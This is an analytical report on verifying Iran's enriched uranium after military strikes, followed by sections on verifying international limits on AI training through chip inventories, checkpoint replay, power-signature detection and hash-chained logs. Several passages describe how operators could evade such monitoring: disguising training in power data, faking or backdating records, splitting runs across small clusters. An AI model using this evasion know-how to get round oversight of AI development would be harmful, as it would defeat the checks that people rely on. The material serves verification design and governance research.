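Destruction is more plausible, since 40.9 kg would fill only two or three small cylinders. According to the institute, some of the highly enriched uranium at Isfahan was in buildings that the attacks later destroyed or damaged. But bombs only scatter uranium, so if those cylinders burst, the debris should contain torn steel and up to about 53 kg of uranyl fluoride enriched to 60 percent.

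The amount of residue in a broken cylinder matters more than whether there is any, because a state could empty a cylinder, leave a few grams inside and break it open. Inspectors should also look at where Iran says the losses happened. If it reported all of them under the deepest rubble at Fordow, where checking might take years, its account would be hard to test, though it could still be true.

Dilution is easier to check. To bring 40.9 kg down from 60 to 5 percent, Iran would have to mix it with about 525 kg of natural uranium. Its stock at 5 percent would then be about 565 kg larger than expected, and its stock of natural uranium about 525 kg smaller. Inspectors could look for the additional 565 kg, but the drop in natural uranium would be of little use to them because they have not tracked Iran's output of ore concentrate since 2021.

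Diversion would be the main suspicion if the cylinders were gone and the place where they had stood was clean. Cylinders may have gone missing in Iran before. Rauf recounts the IAEA's assessment that nuclear material and equipment from undeclared sites may have gone to an unknown location in late 2003 and early 2004. These items included small UF6 cylinders that were heavily contaminated and possibly full, and the agency did not find Iran's answers about them technically credible. That episode justifies taking diversion seriously, but it isn't evidence about any particular cylinder in 2025.

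A mixed result seems most likely to me to be the realistic one, so it's worth working through.

Inspectors might collect residue from the rubble and estimate that it contains 30 kg of uranium, leaving 10.9 kg unaccounted for. That gap would be close to what estimation and measurement error could cover, so the account would appear to balance, though more than a third of a significant quantity could be missing. At 25 percent uncertainty, two standard deviations on the residue estimate are 15 kg of uranium, or 9 kg of uranium-235.

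### Why the centrifuges matter

A hidden 40.9 kg would be more dangerous if Iran also had hidden centrifuges, because it could then enrich the material further at a small secret site. Ruhe estimates that about 350 advanced IR-6 machines could make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from the 60 percent stock in perhaps two weeks. Ruhe also thinks Iran may have had some 7,000 of these machines ready to install before the war, but that figure is based on Iran's own announcement of its plans. The Institute for Science and International Security stopped publishing such time estimates in September 2025 because, it said, a new one would require "unsubstantiated speculation" about surviving centrifuges and the uranium available for them.

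In 2024, inspectors watched lorries deliver IR-6 centrifuges to Fordow, where Iran had told them it would install hundreds more. They had no idea where the machines had come from, according to Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025).

The strikes made Iran's centrifuges harder to count. The Institute for Science and International Security believes the attacks destroyed or disabled all of the installed centrifuges, almost 22,000, which inspectors could still count before the strikes. To confirm that, someone would have to count wreckage in collapsed halls. If the count came out 5 percent short, about 1,100 machines would be unaccounted for, three times as many as in Ruhe's example. They might have been destroyed beyond recognition, or Iran might have removed them. The institute (2026) wants the IAEA's Board to have the agency report more on any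 equipment and uranium that Iran recovers from the destroyed sites.

Ruhe also cites Israeli reports from July 2026 that Iran had moved centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz that inspectors have never visited. Ruhe doubts that Iran could have removed them intact from the bombed plants, so if the reports are right, the machines probably came from the stock that inspectors had lost track of. The intelligence behind the reports is not public.

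Finding all 440.9 kg of uranium would not settle these questions, because it would not show how many rotors a workshop made in 2023. It would still greatly reduce the danger. Hidden centrifuges need UF6, and the institute judges that the attacks destroyed Iran's ability to make more. If every declared cylinder were under seal, a secret enrichment plant would need undeclared UF6 or a new conversion plant.

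### Time, access and staff

Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks* that former officials expect the work to be a "heavy slog" and consider the scale, scope and degree of access crucial. Laura Rockwood, who negotiated with Iran during a 28-year career at the IAEA, thinks the agency almost certainly has a plan for which places to visit first. In the Iran Herald's *Iran's Nuclear Deal Faces Its Toughest Test*, which carries the same interviews, she says the key task is finding the enriched uranium.

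None of these sources gives a date for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that retrieving and disposing of the 60 percent uranium alone would take weeks if not months and require special machinery and protective suits. Weighing two dozen intact cylinders might take days. Reconstructing the history of the centrifuges could take years and still fail. Even in South Africa, where the government cooperated and the plants were still standing, the IAEA needed about two years.

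Staffing could also be a constraint. Before the strikes, according to Rauf, the IAEA's inspections in Iran took more than 1,000 person-days a year. The agency would need to resume that work at the undamaged sites and also carry out the recovery, which would require bomb disposal experts and engineers who can reopen collapsed tunnels. Rauf therefore recommends phasing the work carefully.

All of this depends on Iran's consent. In June 2026, while the two governments were still negotiating, Iran's foreign ministry denied having agreed to let the inspectors return, according to FDD (2026). Grossi dismissed the exchange as "political statements" and insisted that the inspectors would go back.

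### How much of the past does a baseline need?

One view is that inspectors should establish what exists now and accept that parts of the past are lost. The IAEA leans toward this view on uranium, since it wants to re-establish the current inventory from Iran's reports and the agency's own measurements. During the 2015 negotiations, the US government took a similar position on Iran's past weapons work. Ruhe quotes the White House as saying it had "already made [its] judgment about the past".

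The case for this approach is that the most dangerous material is also the easiest to measure, so leaving it unverified while governments argue about 2022 would be a mistake. But a baseline covers only what inspectors find or Iran declares. The IAEA maintains that it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material and activities until Iran applies the Additional Protocol, and even with the access the protocol provides, inspectors would have to know where to look.

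Ruhe argues that Iran should provide a full history of its nuclear program before the United States negotiates at all. Iran would have to declare its past and present nuclear activities, including weapons work, and accept inspections "anytime, anywhere". Inspectors would visit the declared sites, Pickaxe Mountain and the new Isfahan plant. The IAEA would then have to judge that it could establish a new baseline. Ruhe reasons that a deal based on a partial declaration would protect whatever Iran had left out.

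A detailed history would help because inspectors could check it for contradictions, as they did with South Africa's two sets of accounts. But Ruhe concedes that such a settlement "seems highly unlikely", and making it a condition for talks could leave the uranium unverified for longer. It is also unclear how anyone would know the history was complete. The IAEA has already concluded that it cannot restore the record of centrifuge production, so Iran might be unable to meet a strict version of the demand even if it were honest.

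Removing or diluting the uranium would make part of the dispute less important. Iran has diluted uranium before, under an interim agreement of November 2013. It diluted half of its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium to below 5 percent and converted the rest to oxide, which cannot go straight back into centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Verification in Iran*. IAEA inspectors monitored the process and had a current record of the stock at the start, which they lack now.

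Diluting the whole 440.9 kg to 5 percent would take about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium and produce about 6.1 tonnes of low enriched uranium. Iran could enrich it again, so the time gained would depend on how many centrifuges Iran has, which nobody knows. Shipping the material abroad avoids that problem. Either way, inspectors should weigh and sample every cylinder first, because they can't compare individual cylinders with the old records once the contents have been mixed.

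Removal would also leave Iran's larger stocks of less enriched uranium in place. In the example, only the 400 kg that inspectors had found could be removed. Inspectors would no longer have to guard that material, but they would learn nothing about the other 40.9 kg.

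## Could the use of AI chips be reconstructed after a gap in monitoring?

Inspectors could reconstruct some of the chips' use if the operator saved enough data during the gap and was willing to hand it over. They could then check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. It would be much harder to find out whether the operator had also used the chips for an undeclared run.

This matters because governments might one day agree to limit the most powerful AI models, and each would want evidence that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. A direct ban on dangerous AI would be ideal, but the paper considers it intractable for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust a model's weights,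 the billions of numbers that make it up. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. No international agreement limits such runs today, and most of the methods below are proposals or small experiments.

### Counting chips and counting computation

Inspectors could count the stock of AI chips after a gap much as they count centrifuges, because the chips have serial numbers and most sit in data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. Computation is a flow, and the chips hold little record of it. A chip that trained a model all month looks the same as one that stood idle, and its working memory holds only its latest task until the power goes off.

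The count does limit how much computing the operator could have done, just as a workshop's capacity limits how many rotors it could have made:

computation = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × time

The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, the figure used by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed proposal for this kind of monitoring. Real training is slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, measured 40.5 percent of full speed on one machine with eight H100s, and 26.6 percent on six machines joined by a slow network. At 40 percent, 10,000 chips running for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) could perform:

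10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

With 100,000 chips, it would take three days.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose systemic risks, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California's law on frontier AI starts at 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 chips would reach in about 29 days.

Inspectors could therefore tolerate only a shorter gap at a larger site. A month without records at the smaller site is just long enough for one training run at the EU threshold. At the larger site, a long weekend is enough, so monthly visits like those the IAEA makes for highly enriched uranium would be far too infrequent without a continuous record between visits.

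### What evidence would be left

| Evidence | What it can show | Does it exist if nobody was monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved versions of the model | The weights at certain points in training | Usually, unless the operator deletes them |
| Training records | The data, their order and the settings used | Partly, depending on what the developer kept |
| Sampled chip memory | That a chip held part of a particular model at a particular moment | No |
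| Network traffic | Whether chips exchanged data in a pattern typical of training | No, apart from any totals the operator logged |
| Power use | How busy the site was; with fast readings, whether it was probably training | Electricity bills, but not fast readings |
| Job schedules | Which jobs the operator says ran on which chips, and when | Usually, but the operator wrote them |

During a large training run, developers routinely save versions of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash. Checkpoints are the most useful evidence likely to survive, because inspectors can use them to repeat parts of the training. But an operator with something to hide can delete them.

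Shavit proposes sampling the chips' memory so that inspectors would not depend on the operator's choice of files. Software built into each chip would copy the weights in its memory to the operator's storage at random moments. The chip would keep a hash of the copy, which is a short code that no other data could realistically produce. An inspector who later found the hash could demand the matching weights and an explanation of the run that produced them. The timing has to be random, or the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

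If each chip saved a copy every ten days on average, a chip that spent 30 days on a run would have a 95 percent chance of saving at least one. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year, out of 100,000, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. If there were ten million chips in the world, each three times as fast, they would have to examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has.

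Logging software and the memory that stores its records must be in place before a gap in monitoring begins. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that chips would need protected memory that keeps its contents without power. If the logging software was off in March, an inspector who opens the chip in April will find no record of how it was used in March.

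Electricity bills provide a partial record of how AI chips were used. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at full power for 30 days would use about 5 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A bill for a tenth of that would rule out a month of full-scale training, but a bill for the whole amount would show only that the chips were busy, not whether they were training a model or answering users' questions (inference).

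Faster readings can often distinguish the two. In a typical training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that read a data centre's power supply at least twice a second. In five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective of eight ways to hide a run escaped detection in up to 73 percent of recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs hidden this way, and in small-scale tests, hiding them required 93 to 267 percent more computing for the same result. However, all the power data were simulated, and the method would also flag other work with a similar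 rhythm.

Measurements on a real chip are also encouraging. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and used five-second recordings to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. Chips also report their own power use and temperature, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses such data to classify workloads. Operators might still have these readings from a gap in monitoring. But Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator's software collects them, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work.

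Two power readings a second come to about five million numbers a month, which would be easy to store. But an ordinary electricity meter averages over many minutes, and nobody can recover a one-second cycle in power use from those averages.

Network traffic disappears even faster, because a message is no longer needed once a chip has used it. Operators keep job schedules longer, for planning and billing, but they can give a job any name. As with a centrifuge workshop's logs, inspectors could compare the schedules with outside records, such as electricity bills and customers' invoices.

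### Checking a declared run by repeating parts of it

Inspectors could in theory repeat an entire training run and see whether they got the same model. This would cost as much as the original, and small rounding differences between chips would still produce slightly different weights. Shavit therefore adapted a cheaper method that researchers had developed for proving who trained a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked it out further and tested it. A check would go roughly like this:

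1. Before training, the operator fixes the data and settings and deposits a hash of them, so that it cannot change them later without inspectors noticing.
2. A public formula turns the hash of the data into the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
3. During training, the operator saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. After the run, inspectors choose some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
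5. For each one, they load the checkpoint at the start, train on the listed data and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end.
6. They accept the segment if the two sets of weights differ by no more than rounding errors would explain.

The second step matters because an operator could otherwise cheat without inventing any checkpoints, for example by presenting the finished weights as the "random" starting point of a short, innocent run. Under the formula, changing even one item of data changes the starting weights and the whole order of the data.

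Inspectors have to repeat only a few segments to catch large-scale cheating. If a fraction s of the segments is false and inspectors check k of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If 5 percent of the segments are false, checking 45 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. In a run with 10,000 segments, 45 checks means repeating less than half a percent of the training. But if only one of the 10,000 is false, the same 45 checks will almost certainly miss it. Inspectors face the same limitation when they sample uranium cylinders.

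Choi and colleagues also found a quick test that needs no retraining. A model does unusually well on text it has just learned from, so a genuine checkpoint should show this effect for the data listed just before it. They tested this on a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. Checking 1 percent of the data in every segment would take about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. The test cannot reveal data missing from the list, because inspectors would not know to check for it. Repeating the training for a segment can reveal such data, and in their experiments it exposed an undeclared 5 percent of data from a different source. A modest addition confined to a few segments could still go undetected.

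More recent experiments confirm that repeating parts of the training is hard to replace as a check. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tried to detect false training records from statistics alone. Records of invented runs that reused statistics from genuine training looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only repeating segments of the training exposed them. The networks tested were tiny, with at most 500,000 weights.

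*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of every update to a model's weights and repeats 1 percent of the updates while training is still going on. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it almost always caught undeclared data when there was enough of it to affect the model, and it slowed training by at most 19 percent. The practical version relies on the operator being unable to tamper with a disguised program on its own machines, but a government might be able to do so.

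Donaghy and colleagues removed the rounding problem by forcing every calculation into a fixed order. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights this way on 48 H100s for 27.8 days, and training was about five times slower than usual. Anyone can repeat any of the run's roughly 81,000 steps on a single machine and get exactly the same result. The run used around 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about one two-thousandth of the EU threshold.

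*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), published a few months earlier, concluded that promising ways to verify training did not yet exist at the scale of the largest runs. That conclusion still seems right. The newer results make the method more credible, but a fivefold slowdown would be a lot to ask of a company spending billions on chips.

After a gap, inspectors might have the checkpoints but not the hashes that the operator should have deposited beforehand. They could still repeat segments of the training, and matching results would be good evidence that the listed data and settings led from one checkpoint to the next. Such results would be weaker evidence that the operator had not built the record backwards from a finished model, and they would not show when or on which chips the training took place.

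### Why a valid record does not rule out a second run

Suppose a site with 100,000 chips goes unmonitored for 30 days. It could have performed about 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of full speed. The operator hands over the record of one run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors repeat enough segments of the run to be satisfied that the record is genuine. The site could still have performed another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the EU threshold. The record would not reveal a second run, because the two runs could have used different chips, or the same chips at different times.

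To rule out a second run above 10^25 FLOP, the operator would have to account for more than 90 percent of the site's capacity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that verified accounts of "all or nearly all" of a data centre's significant workloads are needed to support a claim that no forbidden work took place there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposed security hardware that would support such claims by keeping a running account of each chip's computation.

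Even a full account has an error that grows with the size of the site. If the hidden run could have used the chips at 50 percent of full speed instead of 40, the capacity for the month would be 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP higher, a difference of more than two and a half times the threshold. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem with plutonium. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same uncertainty would be only 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the whole site could not reach the threshold in a month.

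The operator might say that the other chips were serving users. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors could test this claim. With most current software, they can recompute a model's answers exactly if the operator recorded the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 requests gives a 96 percent chance of finding a false record if one in a thousand is false. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take up a tenth of the example site's capacity. If the operator hid it by inventing a tenth of the listed requests, 22 random checks would give a 90 percent chance of finding an invented one.

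A list of the requests that the chips answered is useful evidence only if the operator committed to it at the time. Otherwise, the operator could invent the requests afterwards and compute correct answers to them. A training run offered as evidence has the same weakness, because the operator could have trained the model elsewhere, or after the gap, and claimed that it kept the chips busy during the gap. Inspectors would need something with a reliable date, such as a hash that the operator had sent them during the run.

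### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Unlike a missing cylinder of uranium, a model can be in many places at once. Shavit notes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, its weights can be copied undetectably. Even a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a drive the size of a paperback. Inspectors could watch an operator delete one copy without learning whether others exist. They would therefore learn less from a new baseline for models than from one for uranium.

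AI chips also have many more uses than centrifuges. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell some of these, such as climate modelling, from training, so the proposal would at first leave some chips unmonitored. The power measurements of 2026 suggest that telling them apart has become easier, but the boundary between training and inference has become less clear. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model generates large numbers of answers and then learns from the good ones. Much of that work looks like serving users. Choi and colleagues' protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces data during training that nobody can fix in advance.

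An operator can also divide a training run between sites. Enrichment can be divided too, but someone then has to move cylinders between the plants. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results only occasionally, so an ordinary connection may be enough. These methods work better as models get larger. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), one proposed treaty would require states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, partly to make this kind of evasion difficult. To match the 10,000 chips in the example without registering any clusters, an operator would need 625 clusters of 16 chips, and would have to buy, house and connect them all without attracting attention.

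An inspector who has the checkpoints, data and settings from an AI training run could repeat an hour of it years later and compare the result with what the operator reported. This is one advantage over nuclear safeguards, since the IAEA cannot repeat a week of enrichment from 1985 to check South Africa's figures.

That advantage applies only to runs inspectors know about. For hidden clusters and runs split across many small sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) relies more on whistleblower programmes and on tracking chips from the factory onwards, which could work even in those cases. Staff may remember after a gap what the machines were doing, but tracking helps only if it started before the chips disappeared.

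## What would logging rules for AI chips have to require?

Logging rules would have to require someone to record what AI chips do as it happens, because a chip stores almost no history of its own work. Most of these requirements correspond to something the IAEA lacked in Iran, North Korea or South Africa.

### A verified count before the log begins

A log covers only the chips listed in it. Like the cameras installed at Isfahan in 2023, it cannot show what left the site before recording began. If 10,000 chips are on the list and another 2,000 are in a different hall, the log can be completely accurate for the listed chips while the site has 20 percent more computing power than recorded. Inspectors therefore need to verify the site's chip inventory before logging begins.

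In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare the large clusters they own, and that inspectors trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips sold before the scheme began would be harder to trace, though inspectors could perhaps still find out where many of them are and who owns them. The paper also borrows the IAEA's practice of inspecting buildings during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms.

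The operator would have to update the inventory whenever chips arrive, leave or break. Otherwise the count would be out of date within weeks at a growing site.

### Making silence visible

In the summer of 2021, the IAEA could not be sure that its monitoring devices in Iran were still running. To prevent similar uncertainty about AI chips, logging rules should require each chip recorder to number its entries and send a short signed signal at fixed intervals, much like the state of health reports from safeguards cameras. The signals should continue when the chips are idle, so that inspectors don't mistake a failed recorder for an idle chip. If entry 4,017 follows entry 4,015, one is missing. If signals are hourly and the 14:00 signal does not arrive, inspectors know that the record after 13:00 is in doubt.

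An operator could delete an entry and renumber the rest, so the recorder should also chain the entries together. It calculates a hash, the short code described earlier, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Calculated from | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, chips 1–1,000, job A | Entry 1 | 7c1 |
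| 2 | 10:00, chips 1–1,000, job B | Entry 2 and 7c1 | e09 |
| 3 | 11:00, chips 1–1,000, idle | Entry 3 and e09 | 4ba |

At 11:00 the recorder sends the last hash, 4ba, to the inspectors. If someone later changes "job B" to "idle" in entry 2, that entry's hash becomes, say, 52f. Entry 3 is then combined with 52f instead of e09, so its hash also changes and no longer matches the 4ba in the inspectors' files. Deleting entry 2 has the same effect, because entry 3 would then be combined with 7c1.

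The inspectors' copy is essential because without it, an operator could change the log and recalculate the whole chain, and the new version would look as consistent as the original. The regular signals are also needed. If entry 3 disappeared before its hash reached the inspectors, entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain, and only the missing 11:00 signal would reveal the loss.

A mismatch shows that the record has changed, but inspectors cannot work out the original text from the hash, so they need another copy to recover it.

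The chain also cannot show that an entry was true. If the recorder writes "idle" while the chips are training a model, the hash is still valid, because the recorder calculates it from the text of the entry, not the state of the chips. The chain has no information about chip 1,001, which is not on the list. Inspectors have to take measurements to verify the entries and check the inventory to verify that the list is complete.

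### Who records, and who holds the copies

If the operator's own software writes the log, inspectors are again checking one set of the operator's records against another. Baker and colleagues therefore consider separate devices, such as power meters, in tamper-evident housings that inspectors examine at random. The operator has reason to distrust these devices, since one might contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, and that the operator scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

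The rule also has to specify where the logs go. If the operator holds the only copy, it could become as useless to inspectors as the recordings that Iran kept under seal.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices on site under the owner's supervision, because sending data out could create security problems. This protects secrets but lets the host deny inspectors access. One compromise would be to send out only the hashes and regular signals as they are produced, and keep the full record, encrypted, in two places, one of them beyond the host's control. The hashes would expose any alteration, and the second copy would remain if a fire destroyed the first or the host withheld it. The recorder would need to add a random number to each entry before calculating the hash. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short entry such as "idle" and use the hash to confirm the guess.

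### How long to keep the record

South Africa's old plant records survived by luck, and a logging rule should not depend on that. The rule could forbid operators from deleting logs until inspectors have finished checking the period they cover, and require operators to keep the essential parts for much longer.

Some of those parts are small. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so one hash per chip per minute at a site with 100,000 chips comes to about 1.7 terabytes a year. Operators could keep the hashes for decades. Saved model weights and training data take more space, but developers have their own reasons for keeping much of it.

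Users' questions to a model are the most sensitive records. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might store them for only a few days if nobody finds a discrepancy. This works only if the checks happen within those days, so the rule should also require deletion to stop automatically as soon as a gap or mismatch appears.

### How long a gap can inspectors tolerate?

The longest tolerable gap is the time the unrecorded chips would need to reach the computing threshold that the rule is meant to protect:

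longest gap = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved)

The share should be the highest an operator could plausibly reach, since a lower figure would make the limit too generous. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly achieves around 50 percent of a chip's theoretical speed. They also suggest a safety margin, such as setting limits at half the real threshold, because violations of different kinds could add up. For chips that perform 10^15 operations per second and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the results are:

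| Chips without a record | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Limit with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 231 days | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 23 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 56 hours | 28 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours |

Inspectors learn of a break only when the next signal fails to arrive, so they have only part of this time to respond. At the site with 100,000 chips, a daily signal could leave them only four hours, while an hourly signal would leave 27. At a site with a million chips, even an hourly signal leaves less than two hours, which is hardly enough for an inspector to get there. A site of that size would need inspectors living nearby or a response that does not require travel.

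How urgently inspectors need to respond depends on how many chips have lost their record, which may be far fewer than the site contains. If one recorder covers the whole building, its failure affects every chip, whereas the failure of a recorder on a single rack affects perhaps a few dozen. A single chip would take more than 600 years to reach the threshold, so inspectors don't need to rush to a data centre because of one broken sensor.

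Small logging failures still add up, as separate gaps do at a centrifuge workshop, so a rule should count all the unrecorded chip-hours over a period such as a year. The same threshold can be written as an allowance of chip-hours. One chip running at half speed performs 1.8 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. Three gaps of 20 hours each at the site with 100,000 chips would total 6 million chip-hours and exceed that allowance, even though each gap was within the 28-hour limit.

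The rule should also contain the formula instead of a fixed number of days. If the next generation of chips is three times as fast, every limit in the table falls to a third of its current value. The threshold may also need to fall, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Iran and the IAEA repeatedly negotiated over a gap in monitoring while it grew, as in their 2021 dispute about Karaj. A logging rule for AI chips should specify the response to a failure before one occurs.

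Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate a site more closely, or demand access that the rules would not normally allow. In extreme cases, they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Partial penalties would also be possible. Studies of arms control have found that a permanent commission of experts from both sides helps settle minor cases.

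A rule could tie the response to the share of the chip-hour allowance that went unrecorded. If that share stayed below 1 percent, or about 56,000 chip-hours, the operator might only have to repair the recorder and report the failure. At 10 percent, inspectors could visit and recount the chips. At 50 percent, the unrecorded chips would have to stop until recording resumed. These percentages are illustrative, but if both sides agreed on figures, they would not have to argue over whether a particular gap was serious.

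Stopping 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate. That gives operators a strong reason to maintain the recorders, but also a reason to resist any rule under which a faulty sensor could close the site. A pause would keep the monitoring gap from growing but would not show what happened during it.

The rule should also require the operator or the host government to report a break in logging promptly, much as the IAEA expects to hear at once when a forklift breaks a seal. The operator or government will usually know about the break first, so a failure to report it would itself be informative.

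### Which devices could keep the record?

No single design meets all of these requirements, and the designs fail in different ways.

| Design | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Signed records of the code, data and models used | Some flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture |
| Network monitors | Samples of data passing between chips, or traffic in and out of a cluster | The fastest connections are hard to tap |
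| Power sensors | How busy the chips were, and in what rhythm | Only indirect evidence of the task |
| Secure enclosures | Authenticated data from each chip | New hardware around every chip |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | What staff know, including about undeclared sites | Depends on whether those involved talk |
| Trusted clusters | Repetition of declared work | Need a record to check |

Features inside the chip would give the most detailed record. The chip would start only with approved software, which would sign a certificate for each model or answer it produced. Commercial chips already have versions of these features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests. But their security history is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this type. Replacing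 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each because of such a flaw would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and replace them if they turn out to be insecure. The network version is difficult to build because the equipment for the fastest connections is often proprietary or packaged with the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at its link with the outside world. This would produce raw evidence that others would have to analyse. The paper explicitly leaves undeclared chips out of its scope, so a site with this monitor would still need a verified inventory.

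Power sensors are simpler and help to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site has done, though with a margin of error. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against operators who disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, starts to fill that gap. It uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including recordings of training hidden inside declared work for users. These measurements cover one chip in a test rig, which is far from the conditions in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

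A secure enclosure combines several of these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design called flexHEG, in which each AI chip sits in a sealed box with a second processor that encrypts and authenticates the chip's data. The boxes can combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. The processor could also block forbidden work, but a logging rule does not need that. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a tamper-evident box is enough for verification, as long as nobody could open large numbers of them unnoticed. This standard is much easier to meet than making a box that nobody can open.

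Staff can report on sites where no monitoring device is installed. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a large secret project at the time would have needed many people to stay silent. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the inspectors, where a whistleblower's visit would look like anyone else's. They warn that this method will become less effective as AI systems take over engineering work and projects need fewer people.

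Trusted clusters are small computing sites for rerunning parts of declared work. The inspectors supply and run the machines, while the operator controls the outer room and limits what information leaves. These clusters could run the checks on training and inference described earlier without giving the inspectors a copy of the model.

An early system would probably combine a verified inventory, power sensors on each rack, regular signed signals and a whistleblower programme. It could add network monitors or enclosures later. Using several methods matters because a power sensor and a whistleblower are unlikely to fail for the same reason, as with the camera and the passive seal.

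### What companies already have to record

The laws in force in late 2026 deal mainly with who gets the chips and who can use them. They do not create a continuous log of what the chips do.

The newest rule is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Export rules previously did not cover most such remote use. The bureau had held since 2009 that they did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

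"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Running at half speed, that many chips would take about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the limit applies to linked data centres combined, and to a data centre that starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres already serving them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

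The rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them, and to know how much computing capacity each customer can use. But capacity is a rate, and the rule does not limit the total operations a customer performs over a year. A company could comply without recording whether a customer trained a model or ran one.

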